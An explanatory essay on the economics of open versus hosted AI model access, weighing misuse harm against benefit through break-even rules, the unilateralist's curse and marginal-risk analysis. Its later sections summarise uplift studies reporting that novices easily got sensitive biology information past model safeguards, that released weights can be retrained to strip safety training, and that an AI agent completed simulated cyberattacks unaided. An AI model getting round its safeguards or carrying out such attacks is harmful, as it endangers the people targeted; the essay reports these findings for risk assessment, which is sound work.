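# Misuse externalities and the limits of the welfare case for free access to AI models

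## Why does economics say that a nonrival good should be shared freely?

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell use of the model over the internet. The choice is partly about safety, since a few people will use a capable model for fraud, hacking or worse. It is also a question for welfare economics, which judges an arrangement by how well off it leaves everyone it affects. When a good costs almost nothing to share, welfare economists' standard answer is to let everyone use it at a price no higher than the cost of serving one more person. They developed this answer for broadcasts and inventions, decades before language models, and it holds only if one person's use does not hurt anybody else.

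A good is nonrival if one more person can use it without leaving less for others. A loaf of bread is rival because whoever eats it uses it up, but any number of people can use the same recipe. Model weights are nonrival too, because a million people can run copies of them and every copy works equally well.

Excludability is separate from rivalry. A good is excludable if its owner can easily stop others from using it. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, but the owner of a street light can't easily stop passers-by from using its light. A model behind a login page is excludable, but weights on a public download site are, in practice, not. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, noted that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law.

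Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user or one more use. On a bus with empty seats, the marginal cost of another passenger is close to zero, however much the bus and the driver cost. For an AI model, it is the cost of the electricity and computer time used to answer one more question. It excludes the cost of training the model.

### From public goods to a price of zero

The modern argument starts with an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1954. He considered goods that everyone enjoys in common, where one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry). Because everyone uses the same unit at once, the value of another unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Society should produce more until that sum falls to the cost of another unit.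 If a radio station costs $150 and is worth $100 each to Bob and Sally, it is worth building, although neither would pay for it alone.

That settles how much to produce. What to charge for access came up in 1958, when Samuelson took television as an example, as Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts. Broadcasters had learned to scramble their signals, so they could now shut out viewers who did not pay. Samuelson denied that this made television an ordinary private good. One more viewer still added nothing to the cost of the broadcast, and efficiency therefore still called for a price of zero. (He did not think this settled the policy question. When a critic took him for an opponent of subscription television, he replied that he had expressed no opinion on it.)

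Kenneth Arrow extended the point to knowledge in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats inventions as information that is expensive to discover and often very cheap to pass on. He argued that if passing it on cost nothing, it would be best to distribute it without limit or charge, and that otherwise the price should equal the cost of passing it on. An owner who charges more acts as a small monopolist, and people will use the information less than they should. Romer, who was writing about economic growth, made the property general. Once somebody has paid to create a design or a piece of software, he argued, people can use it over and over at no additional cost. He conceded that this is an idealization, since copying takes a disk or a photocopier, but said it doesn't matter whether copying is free or merely very cheap. Downloading a file of model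 weights is also very cheap, if not free.

A price above the cost of serving a buyer is wasteful because it excludes people who value the good at more than that cost but less than the price. They go without, and nobody gains from their absence. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a unit of a free online textbook, uses the example of an imaginary radio program. The keenest listener would pay almost $15, the 4,000th would pay $9, and the 10,000th would pay nothing. An extra listener costs the broadcaster nothing.

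| Price | Listeners | Listeners' gain | Broadcaster's revenue | Total gain | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10,000 | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 | $0 |
| $6 | 6,000 | $27,000 | $36,000 | $63,000 | $12,000 |
| $7.50 | 5,000 | $18,750 | $37,500 | $56,250 | $18,750 |
| $10.50 | 3,000 | $6,750 | $31,500 | $38,250 | $36,750 |

At a price of $6, listeners are $48,000 worse off than they would be if the program were free, but $36,000 of that is a transfer to the broadcaster. The remaining $12,000 is the value the program would have had for the 4,000 people who switched off, an average of $3 each. Nobody receives that value, and economists call it lost surplus, or deadweight loss.

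The economist James Buchanan observed in 1967 that a seller could, in theory, charge for a nonrival good without turning anyone away, by charging each person exactly what the good was worth to them. According to Hammond, Samuelson replied that no such seller exists, because customers have good reason to hide what they would pay. Free tiers and student discounts roughly approximate this pricing and recover some of the lost surplus.

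### What "free" means for a model that needs computers

Radio is a slightly misleading comparison, because running an AI model uses resources every time. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, training is a fixed cost that produces nonrival weights, while each use of the AI model requires more computing power. That computing power is rival, because a chip that is busy with one person's request has less capacity for another's. The speed at which memory can deliver data also limits how much text a machine can produce.

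So "free" in the welfare argument means priced at the cost of running the model, with nothing added for the weights. If a year's use takes $40 of computing, only people who value it at more than $40 should have it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) distinguishes full cost, which includes paying off the hardware, from marginal cost, which leaves the hardware out once the money is spent. Marginal cost is the right price when machines are idle. When they are full, an extra user displaces someone else, so the price has to be high enough to ration the capacity.

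Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run, give a rough idea of how far actual prices exceed the cost of running a model. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price toward that cost. According to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (units of text about a word long) in mid-2025, while open ones cost $0.23. Some of this eightfold gap may reflect higher running costs for some closed models rather than markup.

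It does not give the lost surplus either. MIT Sloan reports an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that optimally moving demand from closed to open models would save about $25 billion a year, but those savings would come from what existing customers already spend. The lost surplus depends on the people who stay away, and there is little evidence about them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If that were the full effect of price, markups would turn few people away. But the study compares different models, and if the more expensive ones are also better, the comparison will hide part of the effect. OpenRouter traffic has also shifted considerably since then. Closed models handled roughly 80% of the tokens in mid-2025, while the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had 23%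 of the traffic by July 2026. Lower prices may have drawn users to the alternatives, or the alternatives may have improved.

Charging only what it costs to run a model leaves its development cost unpaid. Romer showed the general problem by writing output as F(A, X), where A stands for nonrival inputs such as a design and X for rival ones such as machines and labor. Doubling the machines and labor doubles output without a second design, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Paying the rival inputs what they add to output therefore uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for whoever made the design. The radio program has the same problem. If it costs $40,000 to make, its $75,000 of benefit justifies making it, but no single price brings in more than $37,500. In AI, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts training at $5.4 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both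 now old models, and finds across 18 models that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price. Arrow thought private enterprise could not resolve the conflict between funding development and sharing the result freely, because property rights reward invention precisely to the extent that they cause underuse. Taxes could pay for development instead, but Jora Minasian, who criticized Samuelson's argument about television, objected that without prices nobody learns which programs people value. This conflict matters for funding future models. An existing model's training cost has already been spent, however many people use it, so the question of who should have access to it can be answered without counting that cost.

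### The premise that use harms nobody else

The radio calculation assumes that there are no external costs, a condition CORE Econ states in passing. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbor's orchard even if the neighbor buys no honey, and a factory's smoke dirties the laundry of people who don't buy its products. With AI, a swindler may pay a provider for help in writing convincing letters to pensioners. The swindler and the provider both gain, but the pensioners, who took no part in the deal, lose their savings. AI can also have good externalities. When a programmer uses a model to find a security flaw and reports it, everyone who runs the software is safer.

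None of the three economists overlooked such effects in general. Arrow began his paper by listing the conditions under which competition gives the best result, and one is that markets trade everything that affects anyone's welfare. The swindler's case fails this condition because no market makes him buy the pensioners' consent. According to Hammond, Samuelson wrote in 1969 that the same public good may be welcome to one person and unwelcome to another. Some of the terms in his sum are then negative. The assumption that use is harmless comes from the simple version of the argument, which concludes that the price should be zero.

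To account for harm to others, economists replace marginal cost in the rule with social marginal cost, which adds the expected harm from the extra use. CORE Econ gives the example of an imaginary island where banana growers use a pesticide that kills fish. Bananas sell for $400 a ton, and the growers expand to 80,000 tons a year, where the last ton costs them $400 to grow. That ton also costs the fishermen $275 in lost catch, so its social marginal cost is $675 and it is not worth growing. The efficient output, where price equals social marginal cost, is 38,000 tons, which is less than half of what the growers choose but well above zero.

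For an AI model, let *v* be what a year's access is worth to a user, *c* the cost of running the model for that user, and *h* the expected harm to other people, which is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. The textbook rule sets the price at *c* and gives access to everyone for whom *v* is at least *c*. The repaired rule adds the expected harm, so the price is *c* + *h*. When *h* is zero, as with a radio program, the two rules are the same.

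Each ton of bananas does about as much damage as the last, but the harm from an AI model comes from a small number of its users. Suppose a model has a million users, ten of whom are malicious. Each honest user gets $200 of benefit a year, and each malicious user does $5 million of expected harm. For an honest user, *h* is zero and the efficient price is the cost of running the model. For a malicious user, the efficient price is that cost plus $5 million. A provider who cannot tell them apart sees only the average *h*, which is $50 per user ($50 million spread over a million people). A simple corrective tax would add $50 to everyone's bill, overcharging 999,990 honest users by that amount and undercharging each malicious user by almost $5 million.

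### Open weights and hosted access

A price of *c* + *h* also requires someone who can charge it or refuse service. Whether anyone can depends on how the developer releases the model. With hosted access, people use the model through its provider's servers and never hold the weights, while an open-weights release gives them their own copy.

| | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider receives every request and can keep records or run automatic checks on them | The developer can count downloads from its own page but does not see what people do on their own machines |
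| Charge | The provider sets the price and can charge customers differently | The developer can sell licenses or its own hosting, but whoever holds a copy can run it for the cost of computing |
| Change | A correction or a new safety filter reaches all users at once | The developer can publish a new version; old copies still work, and their holders can retrain them, even to strip out safety training |
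| Withdraw | The provider can close one account or retire the whole model | The developer can take down its own download page but not other people's copies |

Hosted access resembles Samuelson's scrambled television in that the weights are still nonrival but the provider can exclude people. A provider that hosted its model for everyone and charged only the cost of running it would satisfy the rule, so the textbook argument is not by itself an argument for open weights. Open weights do offer things that such a service would not, including privacy and the freedom to study and modify the model, and a full account of the benefits has to count those too.

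Some control remains after a developer releases a model's weights. A large model needs expensive hardware, which is still rival and excludable, and many people will use an open-weight model through a hosting company that can monitor its customers and drop them. But copies spread quickly. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, holds more than 200,000 that generate text, and according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), five of its ten most downloaded in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Once people have copies on their own machines, the developer can no longer charge them for *h* or refuse a user whose *h* turns out to be large.

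## When does misuse make free access harmful on balance?

Economists call something a public bad if it hurts many people at once and they cannot easily avoid it. CORE Econ gives the example of air pollution, because one person breathing dirty air doesn't reduce the amount their neighbors breathe. A harm can stop being a public bad when people gain a way to protect themselves, as they did with the polio vaccine.

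Some knowledge creates a public bad. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, a catalog of the ways true information can do damage, notes that the genomes of smallpox and Ebola are in the public domain. They are nonrival, and a terrorist can copy them as easily as a vaccine laboratory can, but the risk of an epidemic falls on everybody. Model weights have the same property, so copying them spreads the capacity to harm as easily as the capacity to help. A gang can download a model to break into a hospital's software as easily as the hospital can download it to find the flaws.

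### Information hazards

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition covers the know-how for writing a persuasive scam letter, but not the lies in the letter.

Several of Bostrom's categories of information hazard apply to AI models. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a competent person can work out the details once they know that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a potent method that is already public, which spares an attacker from searching through countless ways to do harm. A model can therefore help an attacker even if it only repeats what is already on the internet, because it can pick out the best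 of a thousand published methods.

Bostrom also describes systems that work as designed but serve a harmful purpose, which he calls an information infrastructure misuse hazard. His example is a government database that a later dictator inherits. A hosted model that competently answers a fraudster's questions also fits this description. His category of development hazards is broader and covers progress in a field that gives many people new capabilities, some of them dangerous, whether or not any particular enemy is waiting to use them.

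In many cases, he wrote, the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of information may be so much larger than its harms. Secrecy has often served the people who keep the secrets, and clumsy censorship can draw attention to the information it is meant to hide. Deciding whether to share a model that poses a hazard therefore requires comparing the harm with the benefit.

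### The break-even rule

Suppose *N* people have access to a model and a share *m* of them are malicious. Each honest user gains *b* a year, after the cost of running the model, and each malicious user does *h* of expected harm to other people. The honest users together gain *N*(1 − *m*)*b*, and the malicious ones do *Nmh* of harm. Dividing both by *N* shows that free access raises welfare when

(1 − *m*)*b* > *mh*.

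The rule doesn't depend on the number of users, because doubling it doubles both the benefit and the harm as long as the mix of users stays the same. The rule also excludes what malicious users gain. Counting a swindler's takings as a gain would lower the net harm, because part of what the victims lose is a transfer to him.

In the example of a million users, ten are malicious, so *m* is 0.00001. The 999,990 honest users gain $200 each, or about $200 million in total. If each malicious user does $5 million of harm (*h*), the total harm is $50 million, and free access is worth about $150 million a year on balance. Free access becomes harmful on balance if *h* rises above roughly $20 million, or if *h* stays at $5 million and the number of malicious users reaches 40. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

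| Malicious users per million | *h* = $5 million | *h* = $20 million | *h* = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$195 million | +$180 million | +$100 million |
| 10 | +$150 million | about $0 | −$800 million |
| 100 | −$300 million | −$1.8 billion | −$9.8 billion |

The bottom row is the net result when 99.99% of users are honest. A provider can do harm on balance even if almost nobody misuses its model.

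To estimate *h* for a real model, an analyst has to break *h* into parts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without the AI. They scale the result by how the developer releases the model, counting public access through a provider as 1, vetted access as less, and open weights possibly as more. In the running example, if open weights multiplied the harm by more than four and left *b* unchanged, publishing the weights would not be worthwhile, even though hosting the model for everyone would be.

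Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are illustrative, but they anchor them to an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This allows a rough check. With a billion users and the same share of malicious ones, the harm would be $50 billion, a tenth of that estimate, which would be a very large effect for one model.

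The benefits are harder to estimate than a subscription price suggests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four kinds of benefit from open weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. Some of these go to people who never use the model. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), such general benefits can justify publishing something even if publication helps attackers more than defenders. The *Framework* also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but the *Report* makes that judgment about models not capable enough to be dangerous, for which *h* is small by assumption.

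Passing the break-even test shows only that access for everyone is better than access for no one. A provider that could turn away the ten malicious users would keep the $200 million of benefit and avoid the $50 million of harm.

### What the rule leaves out

Both *h* and *b* should count only what the release adds beyond its substitutes, meaning other models or tools that would give users much the same capability. If a malicious user could do $4 million of the $5 million in damage without the release, it adds only $1 million of harm. Similarly, an honest user who could get $180 of value from a rival model gains only $20 from this one. With both corrections, the total benefit falls from $200 million to $20 million and the total harm from $50 million to $10 million. The net benefit therefore falls from $150 million to $10 million, even though the harm per malicious user falls by four-fifths.

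Defensive benefits count in favor of free access to the model. A programmer who uses it to fix widely used software protects millions of other people, but *b* excludes that benefit if it measures only what access is worth to the programmer.

The rule also considers only the average harm per malicious user. An *h* of $5 million could mean that each of them reliably steals $5 million, or that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. The rule treats the two cases alike, but they would look very different to the provider. In the second case, ten malicious users a year would cause one disaster a century on average, with a 90% chance of none in the first ten years. If no disaster had occurred, the provider would see $200 million of benefit a year and no damage, and might well conclude that *h* was zero.

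A mistake of that kind is worse with released weights, which nobody can recall. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds this to the sum. The welfare from a release policy is

*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) [*B*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*.

Here *B*(*t*) and *H*(*t*) are the benefit and the harm at time *t*, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which makes distant years count for less. The integral adds up all the years. *I* is the expected one-time loss from being unable to take the model back. A constant yearly surplus is worth its amount divided by *ρ*. At a discount rate of 5%, the running example's $150 million a year would outweigh an expected one-time loss of up to $3 billion. At the 35% that Commey uses for illustration, the limit is about $430 million.

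Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, open weights with safeguards, open weights with minimal restrictions, and a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. He tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, and each policy was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. It was best less often when release had larger benefits. Across all combinations, controlled access was best in 18.3%, but this fell to 7.7% when he narrowed the ranges of the inputs and rose to 32.3% when he widened them. The percentages therefore depend on his choice of ranges and are not probabilities that a policy is right. The comparison is more useful for identifying what a developer would have to measure, including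 how quickly each group of attackers could find a substitute.

Neither calculation accounts for society learning about the risks over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this learning and find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Hosted models suit gradual adoption better than published weights do, because a provider can admit more users as evidence comes in.

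### Why several holders release too readily

So far we have assumed a single decision-maker, but in practice several developers may hold models with the same hazardous capability. If one publishes the weights, the others' restraint does little to prevent misuse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a harmful release is more likely when several holders can each act alone, even if all of them want only what is best for everyone.

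In their model, each of *N* holders estimates the value of the release. Each estimate is the true value *V* plus an independent random error, and a holder releases if the estimate is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is below *x*. When *V* is negative, one holder correctly refrains with probability *F*(−*V*), and all of them refrain with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The chance that somebody releases is therefore

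*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose that each malicious user in the running example does $30 million of expected harm, so that free access loses $100 million a year. Laboratories do not know the size of this loss, but their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is also $100 million. A single laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake is 50% with four laboratories, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. The average of their estimates would be a good guide, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether the model is released.

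Laboratories that run the same safety tests will tend to make the same errors, and if their errors were identical, four laboratories would be no more likely to release a model than one. Self-interest also affects the decision to release. Commey points out that a company may gain from open release if it lowers the price of a competitor's product or sets a technical standard, while strangers bear the harm from misuse. But a company that sells access may restrict its model more than is good for society, since restriction protects its revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

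Bostrom and colleagues also give historical cases. In the 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and all four had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than openness would. Their clearest example of a failure is from 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

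Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position act less readily on their own judgment. In one version, which needs no communication, each holder asks what the release is likely to be worth if every other holder has decided against it, and so requires a higher estimate before acting. If releases are worth nothing on average and their true values vary as widely as the errors in the estimates, four laboratories should each go ahead only if their own estimate is at least $100 million. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead with a release that would lose $100 million then falls from 50% to 9%. A release that would gain $100 million still goes ahead 94% of the time.

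### Objections, and the opposite bias

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions already handle many such cases. A chemist with a promising but possibly toxic molecule should usually pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch toxicity. Society gains from having many entrepreneurs who ignore the majority, even though any one of them may be wrong to do so. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

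*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It credits people who acted against prevailing opinion, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, with a great deal of progress, and argues that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to its specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues allow that unilateral action may have done more good than harm so far. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward action helped. Some of these actions could also be reversed, unlike a model release. Hospitals could have stopped making doctors wash their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong.

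The bias also runs the other way when any one party can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose a release would gain $100 million a year but needs the approval of four agencies, whose estimates are as noisy as the laboratories' were. There is a 50% chance that at least one agency will wrongly refuse. Armstrong advises people who could each block a project to raise their estimates of its benefit. An agency that learned from the curse only to be more cautious would make wrongful refusals more likely.

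A majority vote corrects both biases. With five voters and the same errors, the group has a 3% chance of approving a release that loses $100 million and the same chance of rejecting one that gains $100 million. But the vote works only if every holder accepts the result, and a national law can bind only the holders in that country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws recreates the problem among governments, because the country with the most favorable view of a release is the most likely to allow it.

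## How much misuse does releasing a model add?

In the break-even rule, *h* is the harm that a release adds, so measuring it requires knowing what malicious users could have done without the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to make that comparison for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They called the difference marginal risk and adapted their method from threat modeling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how.

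The method has six steps. For scam emails, an analyst first describes who would send them and how. The analyst then establishes how much harm such emails already do and, third, how well spam filters and laws already limit it. The fourth step is to examine the evidence that open models add to the harm. The last two are to consider how easily defenders could respond to the added harm and to state the assumptions behind the answer.

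Existing tools are the right comparison because withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not do without it. A model that repeats an encyclopedia's facts about a disease may add little, and a filter that catches scam emails written by people may also catch those written by a model. (Bostrom's attention hazard is a reason to check this rather than assume it.)

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people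 made without their consent. People had already adapted open image models to depict particular victims, and the models needed so little hardware that nobody could realistically stop their spread.

### Many small additions

Releases that each add little harm can together add a lot, because each one becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it argued in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), among other things, that existing open models came close to matching them on most tests of dangerous biological ability. The next developer could make the same argument and count gpt-oss among the existing models.

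Suppose that 25 releases in a row each add $1 million to the yearly harm per malicious user and $8 to the yearly benefit per honest user. In the running example, with a million users and ten malicious ones, each release adds $10 million of harm and $8 million of benefit a year. Under a rule that permits any release with a small marginal risk, all 25 would go ahead, and society would end up $50 million a year worse off. A developer who compared the added harm with the added benefit would not have made even the first release. If each release in a series adds more benefit than harm, so does the whole series. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a small marginal risk as acceptable, but a weaker reason not to measure marginal risk at all.

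The amount of misuse a release adds is harder to determine when several developers are about to publish similar models. If four laboratories plan to release equivalent weights this month, each can truthfully say that its release adds almost no misuse, because the other three will go ahead anyway. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst can compare all four releases with a world that has none of them, but only somebody with authority over all four laboratories can act on the result.

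The baseline also changes after a release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm the weights could cause later, because other people keep modifying them. It recommends naming in advance the changes that should trigger a new evaluation.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For many users, the nearest substitute for a new open-weight model is a closed model already on sale. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

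AISI matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that need an expert, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the second kind, a model had to attack a simulated computer network from start to finish without help. One such attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

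AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer simulated networks to test on than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders, unlike well-defended real networks. AISI also warned that the gap might not stay this narrow. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, and no open model had yet repeated them. In July, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3. Aspen Digital reports that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

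*Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer lag in hacking ability for a later date. In October 2026, it put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the longer figure may not mean that the gap has widened. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. The lag also depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), gives four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on those with secret questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the public ones.

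The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on safeguards and running costs as well as on these lags. GLM-5.2 may have added little to what people could do with Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6's provider can watch for misuse and close accounts, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The right baseline for a particular attacker therefore depends on how well closed providers' safeguards work against that attacker, which has to be measured separately. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

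### Does AI help unskilled people do harm?

Researchers call the improvement a tool gives its users "uplift." The best way to measure it is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

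So few people finished that the trial could not show much either way. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group would succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records beforehand, and their forecasts averaged 27% for the AI group and 12% for the other (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling. People with AI tended to get further into the tasks, even when they did not finish.

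The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that closed access was a weak barrier in 2025. Some of the models did better alone than the novices did with their help.

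One explanation for the difference is that answering questions doesn't require laboratory skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They read the conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that required no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

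In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a trial they ran for the research organization RAND until January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

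By April the result was out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can carry out computer tasks by itself. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. People in the earlier trial had used AI for advice, while Claude Code did the work itself. It ran on hosted models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. But two months later GLM-5.2, which can be downloaded, equaled Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so people could probably download much of the same ability by the summer. However, the challenges had no defenders, and a real company's security staff might notice an intruder.

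Novices may not gain the most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The experienced teams gained most from AI, and weaker teams did worse with it. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the comparison may partly reflect what kinds of teams chose it. Still, most trials recruit novices, and if skilled criminals benefit more, those trials will miss much of the added harm.

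A trial can also miss harm that requires only a few successes. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests giving AI to at least 100 participants to detect a success rate of about 1%. Even then, at that rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will succeed.

### What developers test before they publish weights

In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with open and closed rivals. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the level of danger that its safety policy labels High. This was a better test than questioning the ordinary model, which might refuse to answer.

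The evaluation organization METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published what a model would have to do to count as High, so outsiders could not check the conclusion against a fixed standard. The tests also assumed an attacker with limited resources and did not cover, for example, a biology company that retrained the model extensively for its own purposes and then published the result.

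Z.ai faced a harder decision with *GLM-5.3* in August 2026. It wrote on the model's download page that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected, and that the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it evaluated the model with vetted security partners and then published the weights for anyone to use. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

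Governments have mostly tested open models after release. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, though well behind the best closed US models. This assessment came too late to affect the release, but it could still help defenders prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models do not so far cover open ones.

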